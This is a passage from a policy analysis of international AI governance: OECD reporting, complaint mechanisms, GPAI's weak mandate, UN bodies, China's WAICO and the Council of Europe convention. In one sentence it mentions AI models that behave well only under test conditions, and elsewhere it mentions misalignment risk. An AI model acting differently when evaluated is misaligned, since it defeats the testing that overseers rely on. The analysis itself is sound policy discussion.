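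Organisations that report one year do not always report the next. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires organisations to report at least every 12 months. Nine of the 25 that reported in 2025, including Amazon and SoftBank, had not published a new report by the end of November 2026, although all of their old ones were more than a year old by then. The OECD may remove an organisation from its list of participants for missing the deadline, though its announcement of version 2.0 only "invited" organisations to report annually.

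When the OECD (2026) launched the new version, it named more than 50 organisations that had promised to use it, but fewer than half had a 2026 report in the register six months later. Mistral AI, the best-known French developer, was among those without one. Some may just be late, since the OECD accepts reports at any time and will include those it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

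Bogen and colleagues note that only organisations based in a country that belongs to the OECD or GPAI, or has accepted the OECD's Recommendation on AI, can take part in the framework. This excludes important Chinese developers such as DeepSeek. GPAI's ministers want to widen participation, but this would bring in more reports without making any of them easier to check.

### Who checks the answers

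OECD staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but nobody checks whether the answers are true. The register carries a notice that the OECD "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" reports before publishing them. Participants can appear under a "HAIP Brand", named after the Hiroshima AI Process, but this is not an endorsement of their practices or a certification that they follow the code.

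The framework has one rule that carries a possible penalty. An organisation must attest that its report is accurate to the best of its knowledge, and the OECD may remove it from the brand if its conduct does not match the report. A company could therefore lose its listing for claiming to test every model before release and then skipping the tests. But OECD staff do not investigate conduct, so the evidence would have to come from outside, such as from a journalist, a regulator or a former employee. FATF assessors, by contrast, visit the country and ask to see how its system works.

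Losing the listing probably wouldn't hurt a company much either. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments and large customers could count a good report in a company's favour when awarding contracts or funding. Investors might do something similar, since they are beginning to treat trustworthy AI as a factor that affects a business, according to the OECD's *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* But a bank that ignores the grey list may be fined, whereas a hospital that buys software from a company with no Hiroshima report breaks no rule. Companies have little to fear from a bad report until buyers have a comparable reason to read it.

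### What independent researchers found in the reports

Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 reports available by late November 2025, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some of those involved. The reports ranged from nine to 60 pages. Thirteen described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one focused on models. These differences could make it hard for a customer to compare two developers, since one might describe its safety committee and the other its latest chatbot.

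Most answers were "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies often failed to distinguish what they were already doing from what they planned to do. They described red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave results such as error rates. Some of the largest developers mainly linked to documents on their own websites, which they could later change. Bogen and colleagues attribute part of this to the questions, many of which covered whether a company did something but not how.

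Answering the questions also benefited companies by making them clarify who was responsible for what, bring scattered policies together and notice gaps. This could make AI safer even if no outsider read the reports, though the companies that gain most may be those that already cared enough to take part. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped design the framework submitted a report.

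Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 participating organisations and heard objections to their own proposal to rank or score the reports. The objection is understandable, because the reports differ so much that a score would partly measure writing style. But ratings let bankers use a FATF evaluation without reading hundreds of pages.

In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) call the framework "voluntary, self-attested and unverified". They consider version 2.0 an improvement, but point out that it still does not ask companies which AI risks they face or which safeguards address each risk. A developer could complete the report without naming any risk from its own systems.

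Research by Saeri and colleagues suggests that companies will often leave out the most awkward risks if nobody asks about them. The researchers examined public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies. Among the general-purpose AI developers in the sample, 85% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that people did not intend. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded at the time, so the figures may not hold for the most advanced developers.

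Saeri and colleagues compare AI reporting today with climate reporting before governments agreed on a common format. They cite research which found that when the UK made listed companies publish their emissions, those companies cut them by about 8% relative to similar European firms. That result came from compulsory reporting of a quantity that others could measure. Reporting under the Hiroshima framework is voluntary and doesn't involve such a quantity, but the framework could still supply the common format if a government later made reporting compulsory.

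The reports also show how much companies respond to binding law. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, an article for the news service MLex, noted that participants emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Some of the good practice in the reports may therefore be due to the AI Act rather than the code.

### Complaints to National Contact Points

Besides reports, the OECD uses complaints to put pressure on companies. Its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises set out how companies should behave on matters such as human rights, labour and the environment, and a 2023 revision expanded their coverage of technology. The Guidelines do not bind companies, but a binding OECD Decision requires the roughly 50 governments that have accepted them to set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes the Guidelines and hears complaints.

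People or organisations from any country can complain to a National Contact Point about a company operating in or from its country, according to the OECD's *2025 Annual Report on NCP Activity* (2026). A data worker in Kenya could therefore take a complaint about an American AI developer to the US office. The office first decides whether the complaint deserves further examination. That decision is not a verdict on the company, as the UK National Contact Point's *Initial assessment* (2026) of a climate charity's complaint against Virgin Atlantic makes clear. If the case goes forward, the office usually offers mediation. If mediation fails, it publishes a statement, which may include recommendations and, in some countries, a finding on whether the company followed the Guidelines.

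A company can refuse to take part, and the office cannot fine it or order it to pay compensation. Any consequences depend on the government. In 2015 Canada's office told China Gold, a mining company that had ignored its offer of mediation, that this would count against the company if it sought certain kinds of government help with trade. The US office, which would be the natural place for complaints about most leading AI developers, has traditionally declined to rule on whether companies broke the Guidelines.

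More companies came to mediation in 2025 than in earlier years, but a smaller share of cases ended in agreement. The offices also made more recommendations and findings. The offices vary in quality, since some lack the staff and money to do the job properly, and about a quarter had not yet updated their procedures to match the 2023 Guidelines.

Complainants in AI cases now have a more detailed text to cite. On 26 January 2026, two OECD committees approved the *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which explains how companies should apply both the Guidelines and the OECD AI Principles when they develop or use AI. Due diligence here means looking for harm that a company's activities might cause, preventing or reducing it, checking whether this worked, and helping to repair any damage. For example, a bank that buys a tool for scoring loan applications would be expected to check whether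 the tool treats some groups unfairly, even though another company built it.

In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, a network of civil society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, is disappointed that the guidance does not identify the many risks that AI poses to people and the environment. That omission could help a company defend itself against a complaint by arguing that it had no reason to look for a harm the guidance never mentions. The network still considers the text useful because it applies the OECD's established due diligence approach to AI.

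No one appears to have used this route so far against an AI developer over the harms of its models, although a complaint could be pending without much publicity. The nearest precedents concern surveillance. In 2013 Privacy International, a campaign group, complained to the UK office about Gamma International, a company whose spyware had allegedly helped Bahrain's government monitor activists. The office could not confirm that Gamma had supplied Bahrain, but it found that the company had not met the Guidelines' human rights standards, partly because it lacked a proper due diligence process. A complaint about an AI model could succeed on the same ground, without proof that the model had caused a particular injury.

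## The trade-off between a strong mandate and wide membership

Governments had reasons not to set up GPAI with assessors and public ratings like those of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF). Fewer states join a body with stricter obligations, and those that stay out may be the ones whose conduct matters most.

### Why governments prefer weak bodies

A sovereignty cost is the freedom of decision that a state gives up when it accepts an international commitment. The state gives up little if a minister only has to attend a meeting, more if a treaty sets the content of its national law, and still more if an outside court or agency decides what the treaty means.

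Political scientists call law "hard" when it is binding, precise and applied by a third party, and "soft" when it is weaker on any of these counts. Soft law therefore includes treaties too vague to enforce as well as non-binding texts. Hard law makes promises more believable, because a state that breaks one can face legal action. Soft law requires states to give up less sovereignty, is easier to agree on and leaves room to adjust when nobody knows how a problem will develop. Suppose two governments both want developers to test powerful AI models but disagree about which tests to use. They would have to settle the disagreement before adopting a detailed treaty, but both could start now under a recommendation to test "appropriately".

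In *Organization without delegation*, Vabulas and Snidal (2013) apply similar reasoning to informal intergovernmental organisations, such as the G7 and G20, which have no founding treaty or no permanent secretariat. They argue that states use these bodies to protect their sovereignty, keep control of information, act quickly and avoid bureaucracy. GPAI fits this description fairly well, since it has no treaty and its staff belong to the OECD. *The Supply of Informal International Governance* (Manulak and Snidal) reports that the number of informal organisations has risen from 27 to more than 140 since 1990, while the number of formal ones has risen only from 320 to 340.

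This explanation works best when states are roughly equal and want similar things. Other scholars put more weight on power. Daugirdas and Linos (2023) describe powerful Western states that turned to smaller, more flexible bodies because they were tired of losing votes to developing countries. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, also considers domestic politics. A government may prefer an informal body because it knows its legislature would reject a formal one, or because its negotiators want to keep their discretion. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty but could join GPAI without a vote. Roger adds that when states disagree about how formal a body should be, power helps decide whose preference wins. This fits events in 2020, when the United States joined GPAI only after the body's scope had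 changed.

### Depth, and why good compliance can mislead

Weak agreements often have excellent compliance records. In the 1990s, an influential group of scholars concluded from such records that international rules seldom need enforcement. In their view, states mostly break rules because the text is unclear, they lack the means to comply or circumstances change. They therefore recommended technical help, better dispute settlement and more openness about what each state was doing.

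Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states choose which agreements to make. They compared judging agreements by compliance to judging school orchestras by the number of wrong notes. An orchestra that stops rehearsing can still make few mistakes by playing easier pieces, so a clean performance does not prove that rehearsals are useless. To allow for difficulty, they measured an agreement's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. For example, a rule that AI developers must publish a safety policy has almost no depth if they all publish one already, while a rule that they must hold back a profitable model until it passes an outside test has a good deal.

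Downs and colleagues used a model of two countries' tariffs to explain why deeper agreements need more enforcement. Without a treaty, each country charges a tariff of 100%. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains even more if it cheats while the other complies. The threat of retaliation deters cheating. In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a threat of two periods of retaliation. As the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so the threatened retaliation has to last longer. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the same pattern should appear wherever countries can gain by cheating.

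The best real example from Downs and colleagues is oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, international rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and actual discharges were three to 30 times the limit or more. After 1978 the rules also required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. Part of the improvement must have come from easier checking, because an inspector can see a tank but not a discharge far out at sea. Still, Downs and colleagues have a point that inspection would have been less persuasive without the power to detain.

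Downs and colleagues have more difficulty explaining the arms treaties at the end of the Cold War. One of these treaties cut the strategic nuclear warheads it covered by 40%, with no provision for enforcement. They answer that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what the governments wanted, so the cuts were less deep than they looked. That may be true, but the theory becomes hard to disprove if every agreement that looks deep but lacks enforcement is reinterpreted as shallow. They also concede that technology, prices and new ideas have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

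Their criticism of compliance statistics has held up better. Putnam recounts in *Resurrecting compliance* that empirical researchers later paid much less attention to compliance. The criticism means that GPAI members' good record of following the OECD's AI Principles is little evidence of whether they would follow stricter ones.

The depth of an agreement also affects who should belong to it. Downs and colleagues suggest that a regime could admit only states that will rarely want to cheat, then set and enforce higher standards among them. This might explain why many deep agreements have few members and many large ones are shallow. They say they "do not know" whether states have to choose between tackling a problem aggressively and building a wide community.

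### An invented example

An invented example shows when a strict body with few members would do more good than a lenient one with many. On a strictness scale of 0 to 10, five states, A to E, will accept rules up to levels 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 respectively. The body chooses one level, and every state that can accept it joins. The body's effect is the strictness of its rules multiplied by the share of frontier AI development (work on the most capable models) that its members host.

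| Strictness | Members | Effect if each state hosts 20% | Effect if A hosts 80% and the others 5% each | Effect if E hosts 80% and the others 5% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | B, C, D, E | 3.2 | 0.8 | 3.8 |
| 6 | C, D, E | 3.6 | 0.9 | 5.4 |
| 8 | D, E | 3.2 | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 10 | E | 2.0 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

When development is evenly spread, the best choice is a strictness of 6, even though A and B stay out. When A hosts most developers, the most lenient rules work best because they are the only ones A will accept. The best choice changes when A's share passes about 56%, if the other four divide the rest equally. Concentration does not always favor lenient rules, because if E hosts most developers, the best result comes from E regulating them strictly on its own, and the international body adds nothing.

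AI development is closer to the two concentrated cases than to the even one. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of total AI investment of $763 billion in the United States, $97 billion in China, and $46 billion in France and Germany combined. The United States accounts for 84% of the four countries' total. Investment is only a rough guide to where companies build frontier models, but a body without the United States would leave out much of that work.

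If the United States resembles state A, the concessions that brought it into GPAI make sense, but only if the remaining rules are still somewhat strict. Rules that require nothing of members have no effect, even if every state joins.

The example's most important omission is probably time. If rules began at 2 and every state's limit rose by one point a year as officials learned more, all five could accept a strictness of 6 after four years. When development is evenly spread, that would be better than anything the body could achieve at the start. But A's limit might instead fall as its AI companies became richer and better at lobbying.

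It also assumes that a state can regulate only the developers it hosts. In practice, a large market gives a government some influence over foreign companies, as the EU has over American developers that want to sell there. But developers might move from E to A to escape strict rules. Multiplying strictness by coverage also assumes that halving coverage halves the benefit, which is reasonable for a problem like biased recruitment software but much less so if one uncovered developer could cause a catastrophe.

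### What Washington rejected in 2026

The American position had hardened by February 2026, when Michael Kratsios led the US delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Kratsios had announced America's entry into GPAI in 2020 and now headed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. "We totally reject global governance of AI," Kratsios (2026) said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*.

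The rest of the speech gives some idea of what this meant. Kratsios opposed "bureaucracies and centralized control" and argued that AI governance had to be local. He criticised a UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, for keeping up "a general atmosphere of fear". He also told governments they did not need to join international efforts that were "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination".

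A weak intergovernmental body can be criticized as symbolic, and a strong one as taking away national control. The first criticism is somewhat ironic coming from the United States, which helped to make GPAI symbolic by insisting that it should not set standards or make policy.

In the same speech, however, Kratsios announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to develop "industry-led, open, and secure AI agent standards". Companies in different countries will want their agents to work together. Kratsios also accepted that some regulation is needed to earn public trust, and favoured national rules for particular sectors and uses.

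So the speech rejected international authority over standards and regulation, not standards or regulation themselves. Kratsios said that the United States wanted to work with other countries' technologies and languages "rather than imposing global standards", but also promised to help them buy American AI systems. If many of them do, agent standards written under an American initiative could become common worldwide without the countries that use them ever voting on them. That would be a kind of global standard-setting in which the United States gives up very little sovereignty.

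The speech also leaves room for bodies like GPAI. Kratsios did not mention GPAI or the OECD, and a voluntary technical format that companies find useful would be neither centralised control nor an empty gesture. A forum that asked governments to slow the development of frontier models would be much less welcome.

### Speed, learning and delay

Supporters of forums usually cite speed first. Biedermann and Stephen, in *Why the resurgence of power politics favours informal governance*, give the example of the Ukraine Defence Contact Group. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, its veto paralysed the UN Security Council. Governments had created the group by April, whereas a treaty organisation would have taken years, and it came to include 57 states and the EU. An informal body could be similarly useful after a serious AI incident, when officials need to talk within hours and might be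 reluctant to do so on the record.

But the members of the contact group already agreed on what they wanted to do. GPAI took two years to launch after it was announced because its founders did not agree. Informality removes delays caused by ratification and procedure, but it does little about those caused by disagreement.

Forums also let governments learn before they settle the rules. This matters for AI because even developers do not fully understand their models. Kerry and colleagues note that developers were surprised when their large language models could write computer code. A treaty drafted before that discovery might have regulated the wrong things and taken years to amend, whereas officials can rewrite guidance at their next meeting.

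However, learning can become an excuse for delay. In *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (2011), an earlier draft of their work, Vabulas and Snidal point out that some governments may use an informal body to block a formal one that would produce results they dislike. Others may sincerely want to wait for more evidence, but waiting is dangerous if the harm would be severe and irreversible. A forum can reduce this problem by deciding in advance what it needs to find out and when it will reconsider the rules. GPAI rarely set up its yearly projects this way.

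It is hard to say how much forums delay binding rules, because nobody can observe the treaty that governments might otherwise have signed. The EU is at least one counterexample, since it passed a binding AI law despite belonging to GPAI from the start and taking part in the OECD's work on AI. Forums are more likely to delay governments that were already looking for a reason to wait.

### Inclusion and symbolic commitments

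A body that imposes few obligations on its members can admit countries with very different laws and interests. This gives governments without large AI companies a chance to be heard before others settle the rules. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) analysed 327 AI policy documents from the African Union, the G20, ASEAN and APEC, and found that all four shared the same ten main themes, including education, work, climate and gender equality. They conclude that countries can cooperate on shared problems without adopting identical laws, and that training and practical help can partly substitute for enforcement.

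Shared themes are only weak evidence of agreement, however. The African Union wants countries to control their own data, while APEC promotes its free movement across borders. Turobov and colleagues regard both as sensible responses to local conditions. They may be right, but a company that moves data between the two regions still faces opposite policies. None of the ten themes is explicitly about the safety of the most capable models. Kerry and colleagues, who favour a variety of forums, accept that those with broader membership will have "narrower common ground".

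Membership numbers also overstate participation. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a paradox in which there are hundreds of AI frameworks and principles, but only a few states participate actively and continuously in the most important international work. A small foreign ministry may have one official covering all of it, and another declaration would give that official more to read, probably without increasing their influence.

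Critics therefore dismiss many of the commitments made in forums as symbolic. The best defence of these commitments is that others can still hold a government to a non-binding promise. Vabulas and Snidal's 2011 draft argues that a state that breaks such a promise can damage its reputation, which may make later and more formal agreements harder to negotiate. This defence works better for specific promises than for vague ones. If a government promises to publish its tests of AI models by June, everyone can see in July whether it has. A promise to "promote trustworthy AI" puts its reputation at little risk, because it is hard to show that the government has broken it.

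### Many forums or one

In the Brookings retrospective on GPAI, Andrew Wyckoff opposes calls to replace the many bodies working on AI with a single authority. The retrospective describes AI governance as a "regime complex", a set of partly overlapping bodies with none in charge of the others. Small groups of like-minded countries can act first, and larger ones can then adopt what works. For example, G7 discussions in 2016 and 2017 led to the OECD's AI Principles, which became the basis for the G20's. Wyckoff would rather see the UN bring existing networks together than build a new organisation.

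The invented example partly supports this idea. Suppose development is evenly spread and the five states create two bodies instead of one. All five accept rules with a strictness of 2, and C, D and E also form a stricter group at 6. This arrangement includes A without giving up progress with E, and its combined effect is 4.4, compared with 3.6 for the best single body.

The obvious objection is that several bodies may duplicate work by defining the same terms, surveying the same companies and inviting the same experts. Kerry, Wyckoff and colleagues accept that this will happen but see a benefit in it, because overlapping efforts are natural experiments in which some succeed and others fail. The internet's technical standards also came from a loose collection of organisations with no central governing body.

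An experiment is useful only if somebody compares the results and stops funding the failures. Governments did this with GPAI after four years, by merging it with the OECD's AI work. They may rarely do so, because closing an international body offends its hosts and saves each member little money.

A more serious danger is that states will choose the weakest venue. The two-body arrangement does better only if C, D and E join the stricter group. If each can tell its voters that it has "joined the international effort" by signing up to the lenient body, the stricter group may never form, and the effect falls back to 2.0. Powerful states have the most freedom to choose, because other members want them to join and will change a body's terms to persuade them.

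The reply is that a reluctant state may be unwilling to join any stricter venue, so removing the weak one would leave it with no commitments at all. This is plausible for state A but much less so for state C. Forums could limit the damage by making clear, for instance, that belonging to a discussion group is not evidence that a government regulates its developers.

### Do weak bodies grow stronger?

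Supporters of a weak body often hope it will become strong. Their favourite precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a set of trade rules that worked for 47 years with a borrowed secretariat before the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995. Enforcement became stronger as commitments grew deeper. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling, according to Downs and colleagues. Under the WTO, a ruling stood unless every member agreed to reject it.

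The GATT was unusual, however. The 2011 draft by Vabulas and Snidal includes a preliminary list of about 30 informal bodies, including the GATT, the G7 and the Basel Committee. By their account, only two of these, the GATT and a forum of gas-exporting countries, had become formal organisations or been replaced by one. Several others were replaced by another informal group, as the Group of 22 was by the Group of 33 and then the G20. The count probably understates how often bodies formalise, because the researchers were looking for informal ones and could have missed groups that formalised early. Even so, it gives little reason to expect that a new forum will become a treaty organisation.

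Bodies can also gain influence while remaining informal, as the Basel Committee and the FATF did through monitoring. *The Design of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* describes how the G7, the G20 and the BRICS group of emerging economies have adapted without permanent staff, as governments have come to use them for continuing work as well as emergencies. But holding more meetings on more subjects does not necessarily give a body more authority over its members.

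Researchers know less about this than the confident predictions on both sides suggest. Downie, in *How Do Informal International Organisations Govern Over Time?*, and the study of the G7, G20 and BRICS both describe it as a gap in the literature. Theory about international organisations in general is better developed. Lenz, Ceka and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering cooperation*, propose that a body is more likely to gain authority if its founding agreement is open-ended, because members can then take up new problems as they arise, and the extra work creates a demand for staff and institutions. They also expect the outcome to depend on whether the members are democracies.

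On this theory, the wording of a mandate still matters after the body's first few years, because a clause that steers a forum away from norms makes it harder for members to discover that they want them. GPAI's rules have been more open-ended since 2024.

A body can grow stronger in one way and weaker in another, though. *Delegation and pooling* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) distinguishes giving authority to independent staff (delegation) from replacing national vetoes with majority votes (pooling). A body with an active secretariat may still let any member block a decision. The merger moved GPAI in this direction by giving its staff more to do and every member a veto.

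## The mandates of other international AI bodies

GPAI is one of several ways governments have tried to cooperate on AI. Since 2023 they have also created a UN panel and an annual UN meeting, opened a human rights treaty for signature, founded a Chinese-led organisation, linked their AI testing institutes and held a series of summits.

| Body | Founding text | Members | How it decides | What it may produce | Main results |
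|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | UN resolution, August 2025 | 40 experts, as individuals | No voting rule in the resolution | One non-prescriptive report a year, with thematic briefs | First report, mid-2026 |
| UN Global Dialogue | Same resolution | All UN members, plus companies and civil society | No joint text before 2027 | A co-chairs' summary each year | First full meeting, July 2026 |
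| World AI Cooperation Organization | Agreement signed in July 2026 | 38 founding states by November 2026 | Officially, by consultation among equals | Training, joint projects, perhaps aligned standards | China ratified in November 2026; preparations continuing |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty opened in September 2024 | States that ratify, and the EU | Parties meet in a conference | Binding duties; recommendations on what they mean | A voluntary method for assessing risk, 2024 |
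| Network of AI institutes | Mission statement, November 2024 | Nine countries and the EU at its launch | Members choose which work to join | Shared tests and methods | Three joint testing exercises by July 2025 |
| AI summits | None | Whoever the host invites | Each government decides whether to endorse | Voluntary declarations | Four summits from 2023 to February 2026 |

### The UN panel

The UN General Assembly established both UN bodies through one resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution covers only non-military AI.

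The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their judgement. The panel is mandated to assess existing research in one annual summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".

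That last phrase keeps the panel further from setting standards than the old clause on high-level norms kept GPAI. The panel could write, for instance, that current tests often miss models that behave well only under test conditions, but it could not recommend that governments require a better test.

The first report came out shortly before the Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and Yoshua Bengio, who also worked on the GPAI experts' detection proposal. UN News interviewed both for *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), published by Global Issues. Ressa summed up the report's message as great potential, real risks and a rising "cost of waiting". Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. In these remarks, both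 clearly implied that governments should act, but neither said what governments should ask of developers.

The panel resembles the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the model for Canada and France's original plan for GPAI. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers line by line, but the resolution gives them no such role in the AI report. Diplomats therefore can't weaken a finding they dislike, but they also haven't accepted the findings. GPAI's expert reports had the same weakness before 2024.

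Governments agreed on the panel's mandate more easily than on its members. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, according to the Inquirer. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, objected to how the UN had chosen them and said that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence.

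The second objection is hard to reconcile with the mandate, because governments cede very little authority to a panel that cannot prescribe anything. But majority rule in the General Assembly did mean that the United States lost a vote on a decision it could have blocked in GPAI.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets once a year for up to two days, alongside other UN events. Its seven subjects include safe AI systems, human rights, open-source models and the compatibility of countries' approaches to governance. If all 193 UN members spoke for three minutes each, the speeches alone would last more than nine and a half hours.

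There would be little time left to negotiate a text, and the resolution does not ask for one. The only outcome document it provides for is a summary drafted by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and this summary does not bind any government. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, co-chaired the first full Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

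The meeting's main advantage is its membership. Tammsaar told UN News that frontier developers are "basically concentrated in two countries", the United States and China. Both belong to the UN, but China is not a member of GPAI.

The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs will hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that called for both bodies. Governments might agree, for example, that incident reporting is a priority, but someone else would still have to design the reporting form.

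Neither body has secure funding or a guaranteed future. UN staff must support them "within existing resources", supplemented by voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. The General Assembly may decide whether to continue them during the same review of the Compact in the session that begins in September 2027. A body that may last only two years is poorly placed to maintain a technical standard, which needs regular revision.

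Governments that want technical standards from the UN can turn to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that writes voluntary standards for communications technology. The Geneva Dialogue accompanied the AI for Good summit, which the ITU runs. This alternative makes the Dialogue's narrow mandate easier to defend, provided that governments pass its conclusions to the people who draft standards.

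### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to promote cooperation and global governance on AI (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026).

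Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July. By 9 November there were 38 founding members, according to 曹 and 孙's (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*.

The United States is not a member of WAICO, so neither WAICO nor GPAI includes both of the leading AI powers. But their memberships overlap. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Brazil and Serbia, both GPAI members, among WAICO's founders. They could carry ideas between the two bodies, such as GPAI's format for incident reports.

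The founding agreement had probably not taken effect by early December 2026. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). 曹 and 孙 report that three days later the foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify and the organisation was still in preparation. One ratification would rarely be enough for an agreement among 38 countries, but this one may not need many more. The International Organization for Mediation, another body that China launched, needed only three, and its convention took effect about three months after it was signed in May 2025.

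### Whether WAICO will set standards

Official and regional accounts of the organisation differ on standards. China's president, Xi Jinping, promoted the idea to Asia-Pacific leaders in November 2025 and spoke of cooperation on "development strategies, governance rules and technological standards", according to Fudan University. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists "harmonizing technical standards" first among the organisation's main functions. The RCC is a group of communications authorities, mostly from former Soviet states. Six of its members signed the agreement, so it had good access to people who knew the text.

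*世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (孙 and 周, 2026), another Xinhua report from the week of the signing, lists three areas of work for the organisation, and standards are not among them. The priority is to help developing countries build their AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The organisation will also match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and support the UN's role in governance.

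Perhaps the agreement mentions standards as a function but China wants to start with something more popular. "Harmonizing" standards also doesn't require writing them. If Laos and Kazakhstan both adopted an existing ISO standard for managing AI, WAICO could say that it had harmonized their standards. Writing its own specifications would be a much bigger step, because WAICO would need technical committees and a way to settle disagreements between its members' companies.

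Practical cooperation could still spread standards without a formal process. Suppose Togo trained its officials through WAICO and then bought a Chinese system for processing benefit claims. The officials would learn that system's data formats and security checks, and might ask later suppliers to match them. The formats would then work as a standard in Togo, even though no government had voted on them. The United States could spread standards in a similar way through its plan to export AI systems and agent standards.

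孙 and 周 also report that membership will not unnecessarily constrain countries' AI development or affect their cooperation with others. The United States obtained a similar assurance before it joined GPAI in 2020. Both China and the United States have found that a new body is easier to join if it promises few obligations, although they disagree about who should lead global AI governance.

GPAI would probably fail the openness test in trade law, because any member can veto an applicant, whereas China says it welcomes more countries to WAICO. If the WAICO agreement lets any state join on equal terms, any standards it published could have a better claim to be "international" than GPAI's, despite the absence of the United States.

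### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states, chose to write a treaty. Its *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom, the United States and Israel signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025.

To be bound by the convention's main duties, a country must ratify it, not just sign it. The convention takes effect three to four months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe members. Ratification by Canada, Japan, the EU, Norway and Iceland would not be enough, because only Norway and Iceland are Council of Europe members. A year after the convention opened for signature, no signatory had ratified it.

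Parties to the convention must make sure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people ways to challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider whether to ban certain uses. The duty is looser for private companies. Each party can apply the convention's rules to them directly or deal with the risks through "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen. The second option helped keep countries such as the United States in the negotiations. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security.

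A binding text can therefore be less demanding than a voluntary one. Under the convention, a government has a legal duty to address the risks from a private company's recruitment software, but it can largely decide how. EN 18286, the voluntary European standard on quality management, specifies which procedures the company needs.

A Conference of the Parties will oversee the convention. It can identify problems in how parties apply the text, make recommendations on its interpretation, consider amendments and help settle disputes amicably. Each party must report to it within two years of joining and regularly after that. The conference cannot punish a government, and the convention does not provide for the visits and published ratings that give the Financial Action Task Force its influence. But the conference's recommendations on interpretation could matter a great deal. If it recommended a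 particular way of assessing risks, a government that ignored the recommendation would have to explain how else it was meeting a legal duty.

In November 2024 the Council of Europe's Committee on AI, which had negotiated the Council's AI convention, adopted HUDERIA, its guidance for assessing how an AI system might affect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A housing authority that wanted to rank applicants by algorithm, for example, would first analyse the setting and decide whether a full assessment was worthwhile. It would then consult the people affected, judge how serious and how likely each harm was, and plan how to reduce it. HUDERIA is voluntary, and governments can use it without ratifying the convention.

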